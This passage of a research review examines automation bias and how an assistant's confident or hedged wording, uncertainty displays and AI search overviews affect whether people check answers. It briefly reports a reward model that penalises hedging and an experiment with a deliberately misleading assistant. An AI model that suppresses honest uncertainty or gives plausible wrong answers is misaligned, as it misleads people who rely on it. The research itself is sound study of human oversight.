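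The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then got one wrong, and 18 of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who had no aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 students who followed the aid had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened them all and still followed the aid, although the readings clearly contradicted it.

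Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it looked at the contradictory readings no longer than usual.

In the second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked people what they had seen. Eleven had followed a wrong diagnosis, five of them after opening all the necessary readings. Four of those five couldn't correctly recall the evidence. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, when it had been much lower. Only one person knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and that person couldn't give a clear reason.

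Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Four people are too few to show how common it is, but together with the timing data they are good evidence that checking and using what you find are separate steps. Someone who opens a medicine leaflet expecting it to confirm that ibuprofen is fine could skim past the warning. This may be one reason Yazan and colleagues found no clear association between how many websites people opened and whether they agreed with a chatbot.

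### How trust and checking change with experience

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and proposed a single model for complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately. In the model, both come mainly from how people divide their attention, which depends on the person, the situation and the system. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with monitoring for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

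The model also includes a feedback loop. Good advice builds trust, and people who trust the system check it less. Because the system is usually right, this rarely has bad consequences, so people learn that checking less is safe and check even less. A failure lowers trust and leads people to check more.

Such learning can happen quickly, even without automation. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes an official account of a railway near miss close to Doncaster in 2015. Track workers had walked back from a job without incident while trains were still running, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch.

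The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested the loop. Half of the students saw the aid fail at the start of the session, and half didn't. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 right diagnoses | After 20 right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
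| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Trust mostly behaved as the model predicts. It rose while the aid was working, fell sharply after a failure and recovered slowly over the correct diagnoses that followed. But students kept checking, opening about as many of the necessary readings at the end of the session as at the beginning. A longer run of right answers didn't make them more likely to accept the wrong one. In the first experiment, they opened fewer readings over time, but they mainly cut readings that were useful but not necessary, which is a sensible way to save effort.

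The experiments therefore give only weak support to the idea that long error-free use reduces checking. But they lasted hours, and people use real systems for months or years, so the effect may take longer to develop than a laboratory experiment can last.

The early failure had a clearer effect. Students who had seen one opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they kept opening more even as their trust recovered. Researchers who measured only trust would have missed this difference.

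### Training people with failures

Of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail, two followed its final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had also found that people checked more after experiencing failures in training. Both groups of students had been told that the aid could make errors, so experiencing an error seems to work better than being warned about one.

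Experiencing one kind of automation error may not make people more careful about another. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a system with an alarm and a diagnostic aid. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group relied less on the alarm and made fewer omission errors, but they were no more careful about the aid's diagnoses and followed wrong ones just as readily. If chatbot users learn the same way, someone who catches an assistant inventing a shop's opening hours may not become more careful about its medical answers.

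Telling people to check has worked less well. In another experiment in the NASA report, Skitka had 144 students work with an imperfect aid, alone or in pairs. Students who were told they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told they must verify them followed 3.31, a difference too small to be reliable. Those who were also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59. None of this training reduced omission errors.

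Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did having a second person help monitor. Like the standing notice in many chatbots that answers may contain mistakes, the word appeared whether the aid was right or wrong, so it didn't help people tell which instructions to check.

### How much monitoring is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed signal doesn't prove complacency. An operator with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even one who divides their attention perfectly will miss some signals. Calling that operator complacent may blame them for bad system design. Researchers can justify calling an operator complacent only if they know how often an ideal operator would look and can show that the real one looked less often.

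Suppose a gauge goes into the red for 10 seconds at unpredictable moments, and an operator glances at it every 20 seconds. The operator will miss half of these events. If the operator's other duties are so pressing that looking more often would do more harm than good, no one could do better.

The experiments that counted readings partly answer this objection. They measured how much people looked, instead of inferring it from what they missed, and compared it with a standard set in advance. That standard was the number of readings needed to verify a diagnosis fully, but by the value-of-checking formula, full verification isn't always worth the effort. It was a fair standard for the students in these experiments because they had been told to check, but most chatbot users have no such instruction.

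In some cases, we can conclude that people checked too little without knowing exactly how much checking would have been best. In Skitka's first experiment, the gauges and map were always right and were on the same screen as the aid, which failed on 12 of 100 events. Participants also had a joystick task to do, but it's still hard to see how following two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions could have been the best policy.

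### Automation bias with AI in medicine and elsewhere

Some of the largest effects of wrong AI advice come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

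| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The table overstates the harm because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with unaided reading. The researchers also made up the suggestions and included far more errors than a hospital would accept. The results therefore show how radiologists respond to bad advice, but not how often that would happen in practice.

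*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes another simulation, which tested 223 health professionals with and without AI support. They made accurate decisions far more often with correct AI support, but wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

Effort affected whether people corrected an AI's mistakes, as it had affected checking in the control-room experiments. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults but completed 91.1% of the steps for the most complex ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more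 favourable attitude to AI. Correcting comes after checking, so some of them may have seen an error and left it.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four that didn't, experts did tasks from their own field. Several of the other nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and had a reason to finish quickly. But the radiologists were experts too, so expertise doesn't reliably prevent the bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes the evidence on time pressure as similarly inconclusive.

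A trial in real clinics found good evidence that doctors were not copying an AI chatbot wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. But the trial didn't plant errors, and similar notes can't show whether a doctor would have caught one.

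Doctors can also underuse AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4, now an old model, didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. The doctors may have ignored good advice, or they may have used the model in ways that produced worse advice than it could give.

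### What carries over to chatbots

The control-room experiments compared people who had an aid with people who had none, so they measured the effect of having an answer at all. They didn't vary how sure the aid sounded. *Augmentation or erosion* treats it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

People using AI assistants are also likely to look at information without taking it in, because this depends on what a person expects to find and not on the type of machine. The effort of checking probably affects them too, perhaps more strongly. An operator could open a reading with one click, but someone checking a chatbot's answer about medicine has to choose a source, find the right passage and understand it.

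The operators also knew exactly where to check the aid's advice. Their instruments were few, familiar and always right, so if an instrument contradicted the aid, the aid was wrong. Chatbot users choose their own sources, which may be mistaken. In the laboratory, only one of 11 people knowingly followed the aid against the evidence. Chatbot users might do that much more often, and sometimes they would be right to. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that one chatbot gives advice in the same voice on many subjects, including ones where the user has no established way to verify it.

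Students in the space-capsule simulation also got clearer feedback than chatbot users do. A warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so the students soon learned that they had made a mistake, whereas people never discover many of a chatbot's errors. If seeing failures keeps people checking, chatbot users will get fewer reminders to check than the students did, even from an assistant that makes just as many errors.

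The biggest difference between these operators and chatbot users is that monitoring was the operators' job. Someone else decided what they should watch and told them to verify the aid's advice. Chatbot users decide for themselves what to ask and whether the answer matters enough to check, so a user who accepts an answer about opening hours without checking it hasn't neglected a duty. A person supervising an AI agent on a long task is much closer to the operator's position, with a process to watch, other work to do and possibly long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

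## Does the assistant's wording change how often people check?

A direct test would give everyone the same claims, vary only how sure the assistant sounds, and record every source people open afterwards. Most studies don't meet all of these conditions. Some ask people about their checking instead of recording it, and others change more than the wording. Nearly all of them also test whether adding doubt to a plain answer makes people check more, so they don't show whether adding certainty makes people check less.

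### What people say they would look up

In 2023, assistants rarely sounded unsure. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, 284 multiple-choice questions. When the researchers simply asked the question, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When they encouraged the models to explain themselves or say how sure they were, 20% of answers contained confident phrases and 14% contained hedges. Only 53% of the confident answers were right.

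Training probably explains part of this. Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Zhou and colleagues tested one reward model, which gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. An assistant trained on those scores would learn to avoid hedging.

Zhou and colleagues then showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". People chose between relying on the reply and looking up the answer later. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time after a confident phrase, and about as often after a plain statement. They chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time after a hedge.

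That is a very large effect, but nobody looked anything up. Choosing to do so took no effort, and people had only the opening words to go on. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people read these phrases than of how often they check. The interviews by Warren and colleagues have the same limitation. Several people said they would use a confidence label to decide whether to search, but the researchers did not watch them do it.

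The result for plain statements agrees with Wu and colleagues' experiment on AI responses and beliefs, in which hedged and plain answers differed more than plain and emphatic ones. If people already treat a plain answer as a confident one, adding "certainly" may have little further effect on checking.

In a longer version of the game, people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing, so "looking it up" amounted to skipping the question. When the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, people were soon relying on 99% of the confident answers and 1% of the hedged ones. People who saw five confident errors in the first 20 rounds chose well only 86% of the time in the remaining rounds, even though the AI's confidence was accurate again. Those who had instead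 seen five right answers with needless hedges recovered to 98%. These figures may overstate how well ordinary users would choose, because the researchers had removed the worst-performing fifth of participants.

Assistants now hedge much more often. Biswas and Lin analysed an existing collection of publicly shared conversations up to October 2025, and their software found uncertainty cues in 62% of responses from Grok, xAI's assistant. This isn't directly comparable with the 5%, because the software counted phrases such as "may be" anywhere in a long response, and about a quarter of its detections were false alarms. But a reader who sees a hedge in most answers can't use hedges to choose which ones to check.

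### Hedges in complete medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, showed people complete answers and let them look elsewhere. Each of the 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. Three groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. The first group saw only plain answers. In the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". All three groups saw the same information in the answers. A fourth group, which the next section discusses, saw no AI answers.

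| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |
| Said they had used their own internet search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |

First-person hedges reliably lowered people's agreement with the assistant and raised overall accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance. The two kinds of hedge did not reliably differ on either measure, so the experiment is only weak evidence that saying "I" matters.

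The assistant's wording might change how often people check because it seems to affect what they blame for the uncertainty. People who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the system's own limitations (21% versus 7%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. Checking another source is more likely to help if the assistant is the problem than if the question is hard for everyone.

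Kim and colleagues added the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. An ideal reader who knew this would have ignored the hedges. The hedges still helped because half of the AI's answers were wrong, and people usually do better when they agree less often with an assistant that inaccurate.

The benefit could disappear with a more accurate assistant. Within the first-person group, people were right 52.0% of the time when the AI hedged a wrong answer and 43.6% when it stated one plainly. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy from about 93% to 89%. If those differences stayed the same, random hedges would lower overall accuracy once the assistant was right more than about 70% of the time. That threshold is rough because the differences are uncertain.

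Seeing some hedged answers may also have made people more careful with unhedged ones. The first-person group did better on unhedged wrong answers than the group that saw only unhedged answers (43.6% versus 33.0%). If this difference is real, comparing hedged with unhedged answers within one group underestimates the effect of hedging.

### Did the hedges send people to other sources?

Kim and colleagues logged clicks on the links in the AI's answers but relied on people's reports for other searches. After each question, people ticked what they had based their answer on. The three groups that saw AI answers didn't differ reliably in their use of any source.

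Checking did differ between hedged and unhedged answers. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, the figures were 26.9% and 19.2%, a difference that could have been due to chance. People also spent about 23 seconds longer on answers with an impersonal hedge. The increase for first-person hedges was smaller and not reliable.

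People didn't click links more often after a hedge. In the first-person group, the estimated rate was lower after a hedge (9.9% versus 14.3%), though not reliably so. In the impersonal group, people clicked a link for 33.0% of hedged answers and 32.4% of unhedged ones. People may have preferred to look elsewhere because the links came from the same system as the hedged answer. That would be sensible, since a separate search is usually a more independent check.

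But the self-reports may also be wrong. People said they had read the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, while the logs recorded clicks for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source, as one participant described doing. People who saw a hedge may have been more willing to say they had searched. The question about searching also left out any search that didn't influence the final answer, so it measured the use of other sources rather than checking.

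Many people's clicking didn't depend on wording. Of the 94 people in the impersonal group, 50 never clicked a link and 17 clicked at least one for every question, so a hedge can't have determined which answers these 67 people checked through the links. The other 27 clicked for some answers and not for others.

### Uncertainty scores inside the answer

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave eight yes-or-no medical questions to 192 American adults, nearly all with degrees and none with medical jobs. The AI's answers came from GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old, and half were wrong. The page offered links to sources and a Google search panel, and the researchers logged both link clicks and web searches.

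Four groups read the same answer text, each with a different display. The first saw no uncertainty information, and the second saw one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. The third saw red shading on the words the model was less sure of. The fourth saw a diagram that divided the reasoning into a main claim and arguments for or against it, with a percentage for each.

People who saw the diagram checked less than people who saw no uncertainty information. They clicked a link in 31.8% of trials, compared with 55.7%, and ran a web search in 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also said more often that they based their answer on the AI (74.3% versus 67.5%). Even so, the two groups agreed with the AI about equally often.

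Word shading raised agreement from 67.4% to 73.0% but didn't reliably change clicks or searches. The single percentage made people less sure of their own answers but didn't reliably change agreement, clicks or searches. Accuracy was between 61.7% and 65.7% in all four groups, with no reliable differences.

The single percentage comes closest to varying expressed confidence alone, because it left the rest of the answer unchanged. It had no reliable effect on how often people checked, but with 48 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

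Besides changing the expressed confidence, the diagram presented the reasoning as separate arguments, some of which could count against the main claim. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram to judge the answer's reliability and felt less need for outside sources. Readers might also feel that someone had already weighed both sides. To separate these effects from that of expressed confidence, researchers would need another group that saw the same diagram without percentages.

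People who saw the diagram were also less sure of their own answers, rating their confidence at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for people who saw no uncertainty information. Participants gave these ratings after they had finished checking, so checking less may have left the diagram group less sure. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments by Desender and colleagues, in which people who felt less sure looked for more information.

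The fall in searches is less certain than the fall in clicks. The paper's odds ratio for searches is 0.81, which would mean a fall from 34% to about 30%, not to 25%. The researchers also used ten repeated measures to compare each of three displays with the group that saw no uncertainty information. With 30 comparisons at the usual 5% level, one or two would appear reliable by chance. The diagram results deserve more weight than an isolated finding because clicks, searches and self-reports all indicate less outside checking.

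All of these groups also checked far more than people probably do in daily life. Ouyang and Narechania found that, on every assistant they tested, students clicked on or hovered over references less than a quarter of the time. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, the search panel was next to the answer, and several participants said they already distrusted AI on medical questions. A display can't reduce clicking by 24 percentage points among people who click only 12% of the time.

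### Fewer searches, or better ones?

Less checking is an improvement if people mainly stop checking correct answers. The paper's breakdown of web searches suggests this may have happened with the diagram.

| Display | Searches when the AI was right | Searches when the AI was wrong | Share of searches on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 26.5% | 33.2% | 56% |
| One percentage | 21.7% | 33.3% | 61% |
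| Word shading | 35.4% | 37.2% | 51% |
| Diagram of reasoning | 14.8% | 31.6% | 68% |

People who saw the diagram ran 44% fewer searches than those who saw no uncertainty information when the answer was right, but only 5% fewer when it was wrong. The paper's text gives slightly different rates for the diagram, 15.7% and 33.9%, but the conclusion is the same.

The uncertainty scores could have guided participants because, unlike the random hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, they were a useful sign of error. In the whole-answer display, the four wrong answers had scores of 42%, 55%, 75% and 87%, while three of the right ones had 7%, 21% and 52%. The researchers had also checked that the displays didn't obviously contradict one another.

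Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and people search at the rates in the table. Per 100 questions, people with the diagram would run about 10.5 fewer searches on right answers and 0.16 fewer on wrong ones. The diagram would help unless a search on a wrong answer is worth more than about 66 times the effort it takes. In the earlier shop example, such a search is worth 16 times the effort (0.8 × 20 minutes, for a one-minute check), so the diagram would help. For a drug interaction that someone would give up ten hours to avoid, it is worth 480 times the effort (0.8 × 600 minutes), so the diagram would do more harm than good.

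The evidence for better targeting is still weak. The paper reports a reliable interaction between display and correctness only for use of the links, not for web searches. With only four right answers and four wrong ones, the difference might also come from the subjects of the questions, because people may have been more curious about some drugs than others.

The figures for link clicks suggest the opposite. In the same breakdown, the click rate for wrong answers was 85.1% with no uncertainty information and 36.6% with the diagram. For right answers, it fell from 39.3% to 20.2%. If these figures are correct, the diagram discouraged many useful clicks. But the uncertainty range for the 85.1% extends above 100%, which is impossible for a share of trials, and the text gives the diagram's rates as 11.8% and 20.4%. The text also reports no reliable difference between right and wrong answers for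 the group without uncertainty information, despite the gap between 39.3% and 85.1%. The click figures are too inconsistent to show whether clicking became better or worse targeted.

### Half a million replies to real answers

Biswas and Lin studied everyday use, in which people chose their own questions. They started with 489,283 exchanges and kept those in which a user engaged with a checkable answer. They then compared answers with and without particular cues, adjusting for the opening topic, the model, and the answer's length and place in the conversation.

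The table gives relative risk ratios with their 95% confidence intervals. For requests for evidence, a ratio of 1.10 means that there were 10% more requests per accepted answer when the cue was present.

| Cue in the answer | User asked for evidence or confirmation | User disputed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 1.10 (1.07 to 1.14) | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.07) |
| Confidence | 0.96 (0.84 to 1.11) | 1.08 (1.05 to 1.11) |

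The association with uncertainty is reliable but small. Just after accepting one answer, users asked for evidence about the next one roughly 13 times for every 100 times they accepted it. A ratio of 1.10 would raise that to about 14. The ratio was 1.18 in conversations that began with writing and 1.08 in those that began with a search for information. There was no clear link in conversations that began with a request for practical guidance.

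Confident phrases had no clear association with how often users asked for evidence. The estimate is compatible with anything from 16% fewer requests to 11% more. Users disputed answers with confident phrases slightly more often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if such phrases simply made users less likely to object. However, only explicit claims of certainty counted as confident phrases. Many of the answers without them were plain statements, which readers may already have taken as confident.

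Wording also predicted little about what users did next. Biswas and Lin tested how well the eleven features they had coded, which included tone, links and refusals, distinguished the three kinds of user reply. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features scored 0.551. The opening topic, the type of request and the place in the conversation together predicted replies better, scoring 0.592, though both scores are low.

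These logs can't be used to determine whether confidence makes people stop checking. The most serious problem is that Biswas and Lin excluded every answer that received no reply. Someone who reads a confident answer, believes it and closes the window has stopped checking, but the data omit that last exchange.

The logs also omit clicks and outside searches. Suppose that of 100 users who see a hedge, 30 search elsewhere and 10 ask the assistant for evidence, while of 100 who see a plain answer, 10 search elsewhere and 12 ask the assistant. The hedge would nearly double checking, from 22 to 40, but the logged count would fall from 12 to 10. First-person hedges produced a somewhat similar pattern in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, with more self-reported searches but no increase in link clicks.

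Finally, assistants don't add these cues at random. They may hedge more on difficult or disputed questions, where users would have questioned the answer anyway. They may also use emphatic language when repeating a claim that the user has already disputed, which would help explain why disputes were more common after confident phrases. Adjusting for the opening topic can't remove these differences, because a single topic contains both easy and hard questions.

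### Few experiments record outside searches

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 appear to vary an assistant's expressed confidence and also log users' independent searches. The closest, by Villavicencio and colleagues, varied displays of uncertainty rather than the assistant's wording.

In a November 2025 pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park varied the wording of a chatbot's answers. They gave six people trivia questions with the chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer had a button that opened its source. People used the button 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't.

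The difference is much larger than anything Kim and colleagues found for link clicks, but six people are too few to estimate its size. Sohn and colleagues also banned outside searches, so the button was the only way to check. Some of their other figures imply that people accepted nearly every unchecked answer when its citation was irrelevant, but only about 62% when the citation was relevant. This seems odd, because people who hadn't opened the source should have had little way to tell whether it was relevant.

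*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes a large randomised experiment in which highlighting the system's confidence in its conclusions made people less willing to trust and share them, whether that confidence was high or low. The usual theory doesn't predict this, but perhaps any such highlight reminds readers that the system can be wrong. People who trusted AI search more also clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results, so people may click out of interest in a subject as well as doubt about an answer.

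The browser extension that Yazan and colleagues used to study warmth could help fill the gap, because it would work just as well with plain, hedged and emphatic versions of an answer. But such a study isn't easy to run. Most people dropped out of the warmth study after the introduction because of the extension, and those willing to install one may not be typical. Participants could also see AI summaries in their search results, which change often and may differ between people. A fixed set of pages would avoid that problem but make the search less realistic.

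## How much searching does having an AI answer replace?

Having an AI answer can be enough to end a search, even if the assistant doesn't sound especially sure. None of the main studies comparing people with and without an AI answer varied how sure the AI sounded. The answers came in the AI's usual fluent style, so the results combine the effect of having an answer with any effect of that style.

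### What AI Overviews do to clicks

The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, they clicked a search result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

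These differences remained after the Pew researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. But two queries of the same length can need very different amounts of reading, so the searches may still have differed in ways that affected the results. "Ending a session" is also a loose measure because it included anyone who left the browser for five seconds. Someone who opened a chatbot app or went to read the leaflet in a medicine packet would count as having stopped.

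Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem of differing searches by choosing at random who saw overviews. In January and February 2026, 1,065 American Google users installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed every AI Overview for 374 users and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It changed nothing for another 396, and showed the remaining 295 Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style page, whenever they searched. More than 95% of the people whose overviews were removed didn't notice a change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

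The table compares people who saw overviews with people whose overviews were hidden. It counts clicks to outside websites, leaving out adverts.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search that triggered an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches without a click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search when the overview belonged at the top | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search when it belonged lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
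| Clicks per search that triggered no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Overviews therefore cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without a click by 33%. Those percentages and the table come from the April 2026 draft. The figures in the 17 June revision are 39.8% and 34.5%, according to PPC Land. Pew's earlier observational data imply that clicks fell by nearly half, which is fairly close to these estimates.

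The last row of the table covers pages where there was nothing for the extension to hide. Clicking hardly differed between the two groups on those pages, so they probably had similar habits to begin with.

Even this experiment didn't isolate the effect of the answer, because hiding an overview at the top of the page also moves the ordinary results up. Overviews lower down made no difference to clicks. That would fit with people stopping once they have read an answer, but also with people clicking whatever is near the top. Google also decides where each overview goes, so searches with an overview at the top may differ from those with one lower down. Showing some people a box of the same size that doesn't answer their question would separate the two explanations.

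Many searches end without a click even when no AI answer is on the page. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to an outside website. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 60% of all searches ended without a click for people who saw overviews, compared with 50% for people who didn't. On those figures, overviews account for about a sixth of the searches that end without a click.

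After the two weeks, the groups with and without overviews gave nearly identical ratings for satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it. Agarwal acknowledged to Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that such ratings could miss a small gain in convenience that people had forgotten by the end. The ratings also don't measure whether people got the right answers.

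AI Overviews had no measurable effect on how often people searched, although the estimate is imprecise. People who saw them made about 98 searches in two weeks, and those who didn't made about 5 fewer, with an uncertainty range from 22 fewer to 12 more. The extension also recorded only Google searches on a desktop computer, so it missed questions people asked a chatbot instead. A study reported by PPC Land found that wider access to ChatGPT's search feature reduced traditional searching by 9.4%.

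AI Mode seems to replace even more visits. People in the AI Mode group clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people with the normal page. However, many uninstalled the extension or found a way round it, so those who stayed may not be typical. In *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*, Lazuk (2026), a search-marketing specialist, reports that Wang, Gleason and colleagues found a similar pattern in a field experiment with 1,100 people. Removing Google's AI features raised the click-through rate by 8.8 percentage points, while sending people to AI Mode lowered it by 18.8. People in AI Mode also used rival search engines more, so some of the clicks missing from Google may have happened elsewhere.

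### Lost clicks and lost checks

Fewer clicks mean less checking only if people would have used those clicks to test an answer, and many clicks are just to find one. Someone who wants to know a shop's Sunday hours and sees no overview will open the shop's website, read the hours and stop. With an overview, they read the hours on the results page and stop there. They click once less, but they don't verify the hours in either case. Lazuk explains that search researchers call it "good abandonment" when a person gets what they need from the results page without clicking anything.

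When an AI answer replaces a visit to a shop's own website, it can still do harm even though the user checks no less than before. The user now relies on a summary that may be wrong and is a less reliable source than the website.

For a medical question, an AI overview could replace both the click to find an answer and the clicks to check it. A person asking about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets might have opened three medical pages, one for an answer and two to see whether other writers agreed. If the overview ends the search, they open none of those pages.

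Agarwal and Sen's averages give a rough idea of how many of the lost clicks were for fetching and how many were for checking. With overviews hidden, 46 of every 100 searches led to at least one click. Those 46 searches produced 61 clicks, so 15 were second or later clicks. With overviews shown, 28 of every 100 searches produced 38 clicks, so 10 were second or later clicks. Of the 23 clicks that disappeared, about 18 were the first in their search and about 5 were later ones. If people mostly fetch with their first click and check with later ones, nearly four-fifths of the lost clicks were fetches.

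That assumption could easily be wrong. People may click again just because the first page didn't answer their question. When an overview is on the page, a first click can also be a check, because the reader already has an answer to test. All 38 remaining clicks could then be checks, compared with 15 when overviews were hidden, which would mean that overviews increased checking even though they reduced clicking.

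The revised version of the study provides weak evidence against that possibility. Agarwal and Sen found that people who clicked spent about as long on the websites they reached, and left immediately about as often, whether or not they saw overviews. Southern (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* that they also went back to the search page about equally often. A reader confirming one fact should usually need less time than one still looking for an answer, so a large shift from looking for answers to checking them would probably have changed these figures.

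More detailed data could help researchers distinguish clicks made to find an answer from clicks made to check one. If a log recorded how long an AI overview was on the screen before a click, researchers could estimate whether the person had read the answer by then. The next query would also help, since someone who reads that ibuprofen is usually fine and then searches for "ibuprofen kidney damage blood pressure tablets" is probably checking. Researchers could also ask people what they believe before they search, because some will be looking for confirmation from the start. If an experiment included some wrong overviews, people who clicked to check should reject those more often than people who clicked for other reasons.

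### Tasks with a known right answer

Field experiments rarely show whether people were right to stop searching, but researchers can find out by setting tasks with known answers. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind from spring 2023. Participants imagined running a delivery service and chose between two large cars, five times. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Some people had an ordinary search engine, and others had a tool built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, that answered each query in prose.

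People using the AI tool finished faster than people using the search engine, typed fewer but more complex queries, and found the experience more satisfying. When the tool was right, their choices were about as accurate.

Queries could have fallen without people checking any less. Someone comparing two cars with a search engine may need four searches to find their cargo space and length, and then has to do the arithmetic. All four searches fetch information rather than check it, and the AI tool could replace them and do the arithmetic in response to one question.

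The last task was harder for people with the AI tool because the tool often gave the wrong cargo space for one of the cars, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. It gave the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one. People relied too much on these wrong figures. Asking the same question again couldn't help them, because the researchers had set the tool to give identical replies to identical questions. Someone comparing several web pages would have been more likely to notice two different figures for the same car. The result is based on one kind of error by one old model, so it can't show how often people would miss errors in general.

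In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) recorded whether people looked at the source itself. They asked 917 people nine questions each about short videos, and every answer was in a video on the same page. Some people had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant built on Gemini 3 Flash. For part of the AI group, the assistant was helpful for the first six questions and then, without warning, gave plausible but wrong answers to the last three.

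The table shows how accuracy differed from that of people without AI. The researchers counted someone as having watched the relevant part of a video if they saw more than half of it.

| | Watched the relevant part | Didn't watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 3 to 7 points higher | 27 to 35 points higher |
| Deceptive assistant | 5 to 9 points lower | 29 to 32 points lower |

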